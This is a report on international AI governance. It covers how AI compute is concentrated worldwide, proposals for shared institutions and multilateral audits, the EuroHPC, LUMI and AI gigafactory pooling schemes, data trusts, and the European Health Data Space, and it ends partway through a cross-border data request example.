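# Shared Computing, Joint Research and Multilateral Auditing in International AI Governance

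## What states would share, and where the idea came from

International AI governance is the rules, agreements and institutions through which states try to manage artificial intelligence beyond their own borders. So far it consists mostly of declarations of principle, alongside the laws that each state or the European Union makes for itself. Some governments and researchers also want states to share computers and data for building AI, research programmes, and a body that examines AI systems on behalf of several states. The idea appeals most to mid-sized states, which some authors call middle powers or bridge powers. These states have substantial AI resources, but far less than the United States or China.

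### What it takes to build a frontier model

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers write. During training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the model to reduce its mistakes. Running the trained model is called inference. Both stages need compute, the computing power supplied by large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

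The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest runs at more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that peak, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29 days. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a frontier run costs roughly $500 million, and expect $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Their evidence ends in late 2025, and the compute in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so today's runs are probably bigger.

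One cheaper route is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that this has helped less wealthy developers build powerful systems. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. A country that leaves training to others also still needs chips to run the models. Newer "reasoning" models are more expensive to run because they work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer.

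### Who holds the computing power

Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The most recent estimate of the split between countries is based on customs records and appears in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, and the remaining 18% or so in all other countries.

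Older figures, based on a count of large computing clusters, are similar. Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share at 5%.

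China is a distant second. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's total is hard to estimate because smugglers bring in chips that US export controls forbid. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China this way by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

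Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a group of states could in principle rent enough to work at the frontier too. It would then depend on a provider that might withdraw the service, and it would be bidding in a market where capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Building its own data centres would still leave it dependent on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all the leading AI chips. Waiting makes the gap harder to close, because the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

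### Three things to share

Pooled compute is computing capacity that several states own, fund or buy together and divide by agreed rules. Pooling lets them share the cost. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) address the G7 group of large democratic economies and argue that mid-sized economies acting separately can only depend on others or try to be self-sufficient on too small a scale. They propose starting with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research, so that governments gain experience and trust before they pay for joint development.

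States also need data, which money for chips does not provide. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia, and models do worse in languages with little text online. States could pool their data, but hospitals, agencies and companies hold much of it, and the people it describes have rights in it. One way to handle this is a data trust, in which a trustee manages data for the people or organizations it comes from and owes them a legal duty of loyalty.

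A joint mission is a research or development programme with one goal that several states fund and direct together, as European states do for particle physics at CERN. Supporters hope to avoid duplicated and rushed work. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first to deploy a new system can win market share or geopolitical leverage, so developers and governments may accept more risk than is good for everyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that safety research benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, which is a reason to expect too little of it.

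A multilateral audit is an examination of an AI system or its developer by a body that answers to several states. The case for such audits starts from the limited reach of national law. A regulator in Ottawa has no authority over a data centre in Tennessee, yet a criminal anywhere can use the model that runs there. Ho and colleagues conclude that a state's own rules may fail to manage the risks even within its borders.

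According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an auditor could already check how much compute a developer has, how the developer divides it between training and inference, roughly or exactly where the chips are, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures. Human auditors need some access and trust to do this. Software could help by keeping records that are hard to falsify.

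### Access in exchange for oversight

Many proposals combine these elements. *AI Multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, proposes that a small coalition of middle powers co-own compute, data, models and the means of evaluating them, and outlines a 36-month plan for doing so. Bioni and colleagues propose a joint project with high transparency standards so that outsiders can oversee it.

The combination also has a strategic purpose. If a treaty that lets inspectors examine members' large training runs makes dangerous systems rarer, every state is safer, including those that never signed. But only members bear the burden of inspection and the worry that the rules will hold back their own industry. Each state therefore has a reason to stay out and let the others sign, which Dennis and colleagues describe as a collective action problem. They suggest offering chips, access to models or a share of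 the profits only to states that accept the safety rules. They cite the precedent of Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers.

Ho and colleagues raise the same exchange, which they call speculative, and add a penalty. States could refuse AI imports from countries that an international organisation has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards. Countries away from the frontier may also demand a bargain, and the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many of them will make their participation conditional on a share of the benefits.

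The bargain works best on states that cannot build frontier models, because they need the access. It works least well on the two countries whose companies build them, since those countries received about four-fifths of recent compute and have little use for a shared pool. The offer may still be worth making, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of a tenfold drop every two years. At that rate, many more states could eventually train a system that only a few companies can train today.

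Dennis and colleagues see several ways for such deals to go wrong:

- Markets may spread AI quickly without any deal, and then a promise of access is worth little. In January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.
- A supplier may break its promise after the recipient has built its plans around it, or use the threat of doing so to extract concessions on other matters.
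- Shared technology may bring a lagging state close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have sat out.

Sharing models and training methods is probably more likely to speed up the AI race than sharing time on a computer, because the computer's owners can see who is using it and cut them off. This is one argument for sharing compute first.

### The institutions proposed in 2023

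Calls for a world body on AI became prominent in spring 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed a "superintelligence" equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tells this history and notes that within a year the search for a single institution had faded. By then, most people working on the question expected several overlapping bodies with different members.

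In 2023, Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed the functions that an international effort might perform. These ranged from safety research to control over chips, and the group sorted them into four institutional models. They openly acknowledged the weaknesses of each model.

A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to establish what is known about the technology's opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The climate panel summarises a mature science, and 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for one recent assessment. There was comparatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, which would leave the commission's experts more exposed to political pressure. Broad membership would give the commission legitimacy but make agreement harder. Ho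 and colleagues thought its aim was worthwhile in most circumstances but were uncertain whether it would succeed. They suggested that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with the technology better.

An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of data centres. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree. They may fear that rivals will cheat in secret or that inspectors will take secrets home. International standard-setting is also slow, and the organisation would have to decide which systems to cover when last year's frontier models were already widely available. A club of like-minded states could move faster, but bringing in other states later would be harder.

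The third model, a **Frontier AI Collaborative**, would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, the partnership that funds vaccines for poor countries. They doubt that access alone would do much for people who also lack electricity, training and local companies to build on it. They also see a deeper conflict in its mandate to spread powerful technology, because general-purpose models that are useful for medicine or cyber defence can also help attackers.

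Finally, an **AI Safety Project** would gather leading researchers in one place, with large computers and access to the companies' best models, to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. Companies have good commercial reasons to refuse that access, because a researcher who can study a model closely may be able to copy it. Some of the work doesn't require it, since researchers can develop tests through the interface that customers use and can often study the internal workings of an older model instead. The other worry was that the project would draw safety specialists away from the companies building the risky systems, though joint appointments might reduce this problem.

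The safety project is the clearest example of a joint mission, and the governance organisation is best suited to audits. The collaborative would pool money and technology. The commission would do none of these things, but its findings could give the other three a common account of the risks. Ho and colleagues did not claim that this grouping was the best one, and they thought one institution might take on several of the roles.

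### Binding and non-binding agreements

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it, while a state that ignores a declaration or voluntary commitment risks little more than its reputation. Binding rules can carry penalties, such as the fines in the European Union's AI Act, but treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. The Carnegie Endowment judged that treaties on many AI questions would be impossible in the short and medium term, and expected progress to begin with non-binding agreements. Such agreements leave a gap in enforcement, and the Future of Life Institute found no initiative that covered compliance when it mapped existing ones. Where no law provides for a fine, losing access to a shared resource may be the only penalty available, so the design of the pool matters more.

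### The eight cases

The eight cases below cover all three elements, with at least one existing example and one planned example of each. The first cases are shared European computers and shared data. The next are two rival designs for building frontier AI jointly, followed by the government institutes that test models together. The last cases are auditors, namely the European AI Office, a proposed international inspectorate, and the newest proposals for a world organisation.

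The same questions apply to each institution and proposal. Who pays, and does a larger contribution buy more votes or more computing time? Who decides, and can a single member block a decision? Who gets access: universities, companies, ministries, or states that contributed nothing? What may an auditor see, and does anyone verify what members declare? If a state or company breaks a rule, does it face a fine, loss of access, trade restrictions or no penalty? The answers for an operating institution can be found in its statutes, budgets and record, but those for a proposal rest only on what its designers intend.

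## States that share computers: LUMI and the European AI gigafactories

European states already buy computers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Its members include the European Union and participating states, some of them outside the EU, like Norway. EuroHPC and a group of states pay for supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland, which has served researchers for years. They own each machine jointly and divide its time. The much larger "AI gigafactories" are now out to tender, and none exists yet. Companies will build these data centres, and EuroHPC and participating states plan to buy time on them in advance without owning any part of them.

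### EuroHPC and its voting rules

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) says it has deployed 12 supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). That count includes Alice Recoque in France, which will not arrive until 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). JUPITER in Germany was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, but it is small for AI. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put it at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.14% of Stanford HAI's estimate of world capacity.

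EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, which EuroHPC JU describes as a €2.6 billion investment. These supercomputing centres have chips suited to AI and staff who help start-ups and other small firms for free. Another 13 "antennas" offer similar support. The EU may contribute up to €4.1 billion to EuroHPC as a whole from its research, digital and infrastructure programmes, and the participating states must at least match what it contributes.

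A Governing Board makes the main decisions. The European Commission casts half the votes on behalf of the EU, and states cast the other half. How the states divide their half depends on the matter being decided. The Council of the European Union, where national governments adopt EU laws, settled the division for gigafactories in January 2026.

The board needs the Commission's vote to launch a call, choose the winning companies or set the terms of the EU's own computing time. It also needs the votes of at least 55% of the EU countries that take part in EuroHPC, and those countries must have at least 65% of the group's population. The Commission can therefore block any of these decisions, but no single state can, since even Germany has less than a fifth of the EU's population. Norway has no vote on them because it is outside the EU.

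After the board has chosen a gigafactory, the Commission holds half the votes on its supervision, and states share the other half in proportion to what each has committed to that site. A decision needs 75% of all votes, including those held by absent members. In an example EuroHPC uses to show how states can share the cost, two states contribute €120 million and €80 million. They would have 30% and 20% of the votes, so the Commission could pass a decision with the larger contributor (80%) but not with the smaller one alone (70%). A state that pays the whole national contribution has half the votes, so no decision can pass without it.

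Paying more gives a country more power over a site once it exists, but not over where sites go, except to the extent that the countries that pay more are also more populous.

### LUMI: owning a share of one machine

LUMI is in Kajaani, in a data centre run by CSC, Finland's national computing centre. A consortium of eleven countries hosts it: Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Norway, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Estonia, Poland and the Czech Republic. According to LUMI, each country has a representative on the strategic committee, and a Finn chairs it.

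Half of LUMI's resources belong to EuroHPC and half to the eleven countries, which divide their half in proportion to what each paid. For example, according to NAISS's *LUMI Sweden*, the Swedish Research Council contributed about 3.5% of the funding, and Swedish research has a corresponding share of the system.

For one half of LUMI, each country allocates its own share by its own rules, as an extension of its national computers, so an Estonian researcher applies to an Estonian body. EuroHPC allocates the other half by peer review, with experts judging each proposal's scientific and technical merits. Up to 20% of EuroHPC's half, or a tenth of the whole machine, may go to industry, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*.

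Researchers in any EU country, or in a non-EU country associated with the EU's research or digital programmes, can apply for time from EuroHPC's half. The lead researcher needs an employment contract that runs at least three months beyond the end of the allocation, according to LUMI's *Get Started*. Researchers in the eleven consortium countries can also apply for time from the national half. A Portuguese laboratory can win time on merit even though its government paid nothing towards the national half, and this is the main way LUMI benefits countries outside the consortium. Researchers from the rest of the world can take part only as partners in a European project.

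Users draw on accounts of processor-hours and storage rather than owning particular chips, and every job joins the same queue for the same hardware. This matters to small contributors because a country with 3.5% of the hours can, for a short time, run a job on far more than 3.5% of the machine.

LUMI also has a reserve, the "director's share", for simulations that cannot wait for peer review. It can support work on national or EU security, or on a major disruption such as a pandemic. Without it, the pool would be of little use in many emergencies. But the reserve also lets very few people make decisions that affect all the owners.

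### What Norway gets for €20.4 million

LUMI-AI, LUMI's successor for AI work, illustrates how a small state shares the cost of a supercomputer. Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers, puts the total budget at a little over €612 million in *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). EuroHPC covers half, and six partner countries (Finland, Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Poland and Czechia) cover the other half, about €306 million. Norway pays €20.4 million.

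Norway's part of the national half is 20.4 ÷ 306, or 6.7%, which is 3.3% of the whole machine. Dividing 20.4 by 612 gives the same answer. Every partner's share of the machine will equal its share of the total cost as long as the countries and EuroHPC pay equal halves, so a small contributor gets as much computing per euro as a large one.

A 3.3% share equals the use of the entire machine for about 12 days a year. Sigma2 says this share will exceed all the computing power and storage of Olivia, currently Norway's most powerful supercomputer. CSC expects LUMI-AI to have ten times the AI capacity of today's LUMI. These are forecasts based on a signed contract, because the machine will not start operating until the second half of 2027.

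Norway could buy somewhat more hardware by spending its €20.4 million at home, if it paid the same price per chip, which a buyer of so small a system might not get. The contract for LUMI-AI's hardware, with the French company Bull, is worth €387.8 million, and 3.3% of that is about €13 million. But Norway would also have to provide a building, electricity, cooling and staff. The larger advantage of sharing is that researchers can run bigger jobs. If LUMI-AI lets all users run jobs on the whole system, as LUMI does, a Norwegian team could train a model in days on hardware that Norway could never justify buying for itself.

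Norwegians can also compete for time in EuroHPC's half, which Norway helps fund through its contributions to EU programmes.

Norway gives up some control in return. The machine is in Finland, a Finnish computing centre manages it, and its surplus heat will warm homes in Kajaani. Norway can't expand or replace it alone. Sigma2 still describes the arrangement as a gain in digital sovereignty, because the computer is in Europe and subject to European rules. Norway is keeping Olivia, which limits what it would lose if the partnership went badly.

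Five of the eleven LUMI countries (Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland) are not among the six partners in LUMI-AI. This kind of co-ownership commits states for the life of one machine, and each can decide whether to join the next. That makes joining easy, but the host must assemble a new coalition every few years because AI chips go out of date quickly.

### From owning to buying in advance

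A gigafactory is a data centre big enough to train very large AI models and run them for many users. EuroHPC estimates that each will cost at least €4–5 billion, seven or eight times the budget of LUMI-AI. When the Commission proposed the scheme in July 2025, it concluded that this level of spending required private investors.

The regulation of January 2026 gave EuroHPC two ways to contribute public money. It could pay part of the cost of the computing equipment at the start and own that share for at least five years, as with LUMI. If ownership then passed to the companies, the EU would receive the remaining value as extra computing time. Or EuroHPC could commit to buying a fixed amount of computing time. Its early guidance to governments would have let bidders choose between the two, but its call for tenders of 30 July 2026 offers only the second option.

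That choice moves most of the early risk onto the companies. They must raise all the money for construction and pay all the running costs. EuroHPC and the states start paying, in instalments over five years, only when the site is ready to operate and has passed a technical audit. In exchange, the companies have a large customer signed up before they start building, which should help them borrow. EuroHPC calls this role a "strategic anchor customer".

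The public buyers own nothing at the end of the five years. That may not be a bad bargain, because five-year-old AI chips may not be worth much and a buyer of time doesn't have to dispose of them. The contract also gives some protection against falling prices, because when a site expands, a standard unit of performance must cost no more than it did in the original bid. But the states lose the control that comes with ownership, and if computing is scarce in 2033, they will have to bid for it like any other buyer.

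The call has two parts, called lots, with different minimum sizes and separate deadlines. The chip numbers below are in H100-equivalents.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
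| EU money per project for the expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven go ahead, they will open with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents and expand to at least 600,000. The 600,000 would be 3.5% of Stanford HAI's estimate of world capacity, though the world total will be much larger by then. These figures do not show whether a European coalition could train a frontier model on part of this capacity.

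### How much of the money is firm

Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission expects up to €10 billion of EU and national money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, says the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion.

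The public total is the sum of the maximum amounts. Four medium projects at €500 million and three large ones at €1 billion make €5 billion from the EU, which the states are to match. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is available under the current budget, which ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating, and on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC.

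The EU also may not pay more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, which excludes the building and running costs. For the EU to pay its full €1 billion to a large project, the equipment would have to cost almost €5.9 billion, more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC gives as the minimum cost of an entire gigafactory. Even if a €5 billion project spent all its money on equipment, the EU could pay at most €850 million. The €10 billion is therefore a maximum that the large projects will reach only if they cost well above the minimum.

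The same percentage roughly indicates how much of each site the public will control. The EU and the states together can commit up to 34% of the equipment's cost if the states match the EU exactly. Their share of the computing time will probably be lower, because the price they pay per hour also has to cover electricity, staff and services. At least two-thirds of the capacity would then be left for the operators to sell, whereas LUMI's public owners divide the whole machine among themselves.

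### The joint procurement agreement

Eighteen EU countries have signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC. Each government that signs commits money to any gigafactory that EuroHPC selects on its territory. EuroHPC then runs the tender, chooses the winners and signs the contracts on behalf of all the buyers.

According to guidance that EuroHPC JU wrote before the call, the commitment is binding but conditional. A government must pay if EuroHPC selects a project anywhere in its country, and owes nothing otherwise. It may cap its contribution, and several governments may combine theirs to reach the required sum. France, for instance, has promised to order €100 million of computing for a site in France, the minimum for the first phase of a medium project, and is looking for partners to add to it.

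States that have committed money but don't host a site may still buy computing time from the winners on the terms of the agreement. For Latvia or Slovakia, which have signed up as contributors to Lot 1, this is the closest equivalent to Norway's position in LUMI, but they would get less than Norway does. They would buy a service at a wholesale price, with no ownership and no automatic claim to a share of the machine.

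National governments may not help choose the winners in their own countries or discuss future bids with particular companies. Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids, EuroHPC ranks them, and the Governing Board approves the result. EuroHPC wants to avoid any appearance that a state is steering aid to a favoured company, which EU law restricts. These limits probably make the contest fairer, but they also mean that a finance ministry must promise up to several hundred million euros to a project it has not seen.

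The regulation passed on 16 January 2026, one day after the written vote opened, with all delegations in favour. But the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) includes a statement from ten of them: France, Poland, Austria, Denmark, Czechia, Germany, Lithuania, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden. They said that the Commission expected binding commitments within weeks, yet they had not seen drafts of the procurement agreement, the call or the hosting agreement, the texts that would bind them. They asked for time to check the technical and security specifications and the financing terms.

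The ten supported the project and said they did not want to hold up the regulation. Still, the group included Germany, France, Spain and Poland, without which there would be little national money to match. EuroHPC had planned to publish the call in February but published it at the end of July. The procurement agreement has 18 signatories, including all of the ten except Austria and the Netherlands.

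States had earlier won changes to the scheme's design. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), their negotiators introduced the joint procurement, tightened the safeguards on foreign participants and adjusted the voting rights. They also allowed one gigafactory to span several countries, as long as at least one site reaches full size, which spreads the benefits and gives smaller countries a reason to join. EU funding is proportional to the number of chips at each site, so if one country has 40,000 and its partner 10,000, their sites receive four-fifths and one-fifth of the money.

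### Who may build and supply a gigafactory

Each group of bidders must appoint a coordinator to lead the project. The coordinator must be a company or public body in the EU that EU owners control, and "control" covers special voting rights, board seats and financial ties as well as majority ownership. The site and the legal seat of the organisation that hosts it must also be in EU countries. EU-based staff of the coordinator and the host must run the critical systems, and the data from operating the site may not leave the EU.

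For the group's other members and their subcontractors, EuroHPC also accepts companies from countries associated with the EU's research and digital programmes, from members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), and from countries that have certain technology partnerships with the EU. An American company can therefore take part in a gigafactory but not lead it.

Hardware may come from Europe or "like-minded" countries. In practice this means mostly American chips, at least at first, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Bidders must plan to run the site on software under European control by the fourth year after it opens, while EuroHPC encourages European chips but does not require them.

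A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that pay for the site, supervises each gigafactory. The operators need its approval before they change who controls the company, move critical assets out of the EU or change the site's purpose. They must also send the Governing Board an audit report every January, with data on how the EU's computing time was used. Disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. EuroHPC's guidance suggests that a consortium that fails to complete what it agreed to build would probably face financial penalties or lose the contract.

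### Who may use the time

The EU's share of computing time will be free for public bodies, small and growing companies working on their own innovations, and industrial research funded by certain EU programmes. These users must be in the EU or an associated country. EuroHPC may also hold competitions for free computing time to develop open frontier models, which the winners would have to make widely available in Europe. If one type of user gets far more or less time than its demand justifies, the Governing Board must correct the imbalance. Each state decides how to use the time it has bought.

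Much of the computing time the public is buying will not be suitable for training large models. In the first contracts, half of the time at medium sites and 40% at large ones is for ready-made AI services, such as document analysis or access to existing models, which suit ministries and small firms. The rest is for developers and researchers building and training models. The operator only has to make its best efforts to free up an undivided block of chips for an exceptionally large training run alongside its commercial work. A state that wanted to train a very large model would have to negotiate for such a block.

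The operators can sell their own share of computing time to customers anywhere in the world. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), published by the digital policy organisation Open Future, criticises the rules for these customers. Large cloud companies may rent a large block of capacity and resell it as their own service, which may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to be the American ones whose dominance the scheme is meant to reduce. New data centres in Europe already often depend on leases to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

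The objection is serious because a builder with two-thirds or more of the capacity to sell will look for the largest and safest tenants. As safeguards, EuroHPC requires bidders to show how they will bring in more European customers over time and to screen all users of the site, including those of a cloud company that rents space there. The governance body must also approve access deals with non-EU organisations that raise security concerns. These rules could keep out a dangerous user, but they would not stop an American cloud company from taking most of a site in its early years.

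Open Future also doubts that Europe will need this kind and scale of computing. Nobody can know that in advance. The public buyers share the risk only up to the amount they have promised to buy, so investors will lose the most if commercial demand does not appear.

### The bids so far

EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for both lots. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, since they tend to submit complicated bids at the last moment.

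On 5 November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the medium gigafactories of Lot 1 to 4 February 2027. Some states needed more time to complete their national budgets and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline stayed at 3 December for the large gigafactories of Lot 2, in which Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are taking part. Companies that had already drafted or submitted a bid for either lot had to enter it again through a new link.

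Lot 2 has closed, and as of 5 December there was no public report of how many bids it had received or from whom. Some companies have announced plans. Polarise (2026), a German cloud provider, said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. In the Czech Republic, which is in Lot 1, the telecommunications company České Radiokomunikace wants to enlarge a data centre it is building near Prague. Sedlák reports that Polarise and the Spanish company Multiverse Computing have agreed to take capacity there and together want tens of megawatts.

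Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the Czech project, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional, and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork. The complaint is fair, but part of the delay comes from pooling money from 18 countries, which has to pass through 18 national budgets. A private company building for itself doesn't have this problem. Before it moved the Lot 1 deadline, EuroHPC expected to choose winners in early 2027. Each winner will have up to 18 months to open after signing, so a consortium that signed in mid-2027 might not open until the end of 2028.

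### Countries with nothing to contribute

Both European schemes give computing mainly to those who pay for it. LUMI's national half is divided among countries in exact proportion to their contributions, and the regulation applies the same principle to the public share of a gigafactory. EuroHPC's half of LUMI is open more widely, but only to Europeans and their partners. A university in Malawi could not claim time on either in its own right, but it could join a LUMI project led by a European colleague or, if it passed the screening, rent time from a gigafactory at the commercial price.

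A "Gavi for AI", the idea behind the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues outlined, would start from what countries need. Countries that receive vaccines through Gavi pay a share of the cost that rises with their income. Donors would pay for most of an AI fund too, and the countries using it would need a say in what it bought. Otherwise, it would supply whatever the donors had to spare.

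Such a fund could be modelled on the gigafactory contracts. It could commit to buying several years of computing time in bulk, as EuroHPC plans to do, and pass the hours on to universities and public services in poor countries. The chips would stay where the electricity and engineers are, and users would need only a good internet connection. Five-year contracts would make it harder for a donor to withdraw after a change of government. EuroHPC lets each state manage its own computing time, so a European government might be able to start by donating some of its hours, subject to the security rules on foreign users. The EU's own share would be harder to donate because the regulation reserves it for users in the EU and associated countries.

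Computing time is of little use to a ministry without engineers or usable data, whereas a vaccine works in much the same way everywhere. Ho and colleagues raised this as one of their doubts about their own model. A fund would probably have to spend much of its money on training and support, as the AI factories do for small European firms, and offer ready-made services to users who don't need to train a model. It would also need donors willing to pay for others to use computing that their own researchers want. European governments are still struggling to fund sites in their own countries.

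## Shared data: data trusts and the European Health Data Space

Contributing citizens' medical records is harder for a state than buying a share of a computer, because patients have rights in their records and nobody can reliably recall a copy once it has left the country. Anyone who pools data across borders must settle who decides how the data is used and what those decision-makers owe the people it describes. A data trust gives that decision to a trustee, while the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a far larger system, gives it to public authorities. The EHDS has been EU law since March 2025, but researchers can't apply for data under it until 2029.

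### A trustee for data

The trustee's duty of loyalty comes from English law, in which a trustee holds something valuable for other people, called beneficiaries. A trustee must hand over any secret profit made from the position, and a court can appoint a replacement.

Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, applied this idea to data in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019). Under the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask to see their data, move it elsewhere or have it erased. Few have the time or knowledge to do so, and one person's request has little effect on a large company. Delacroix and Lawrence proposed that many people place these rights in a trust, whose trustee would use them for the whole group. The trustee could bargain with a hospital or an online platform, and could threaten to withdraw thousands of people's data at once.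 People could choose among many trusts with different policies, which might range from sharing generously with cancer researchers to refusing to share with any company.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, used the term "data trust" more loosely, for any legal structure that puts an independent body in charge of data. Its three pilots, which ended in 2019, covered city data in London, food waste, and images that could help software recognise illegally traded wildlife. These were design studies lasting a few months, and none set up a working trust. The institute's legal advisers thought trust law was a poor fit and preferred contracts and companies.

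The choice of legal form matters to the people whose data is shared. Suppose 40,000 people with kidney disease want researchers to use their records. If their hospital signs a contract with a drug company, each side looks after its own interests, and the patients usually can't enforce the contract because they didn't sign it. In a data commons, the patients would set the rules and manage the data together as a shared resource, but nobody would necessarily owe them a trustee's loyalty. Officials at a state archive serve the public as a whole, so they may properly release records that most of the patients would rather keep private. A trustee could release them only if the law or the terms of the trust required it.

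### Why data trusts stop at the border

Germany has no general equivalent of the English trust and France has only a narrower one. Neither country has ratified the 1985 Hague convention under which states recognise each other's trusts. A trustee in London might therefore owe patients a duty that a court in Berlin would not enforce in the same way.

Even in England, a trust needs property to hold, and courts have generally refused to treat information as property. Delacroix and Lawrence would put people's rights over the data in trust instead of the data itself, but it is unclear whether people can transfer those rights. The GDPR lets a non-profit body bring complaints on someone's behalf. It has no similar provision for the rights to see, move or erase data, and the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 treats them as personal rights that nobody can waive.

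A trustee with German, Kenyan and Brazilian members would also need a lawful ground for moving each country's data abroad, and would have to know which court had final authority in a dispute. Trustees need money for staff and lawyers as well. They could raise it by selling access, but then they would have a reason to share more data than their members want.

### One request through the European Health Data Space

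The EHDS covers the use of health records to treat patients and for other purposes, known as "secondary use". The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* lists research, innovation, policy-making, patient safety, personalised medicine, official statistics and regulation among those other purposes. Each country must have at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use data from the country's hospitals, registries and other holders. Any person or organisation, including a company, can become a user, according to EY's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327*.

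Suppose an Irish university wants to train a model that predicts heart failure, using hospital records from Finland, Poland and Portugal. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it files one application, for example with the Irish access body. HealthData@EU, the network linking the national bodies, automatically forwards the application to the other three countries, and each decides whether to release its own data. They may recognise one another's permits but don't have to, so Poland could refuse while Finland and Portugal agree, leaving Polish patients out of the training data.

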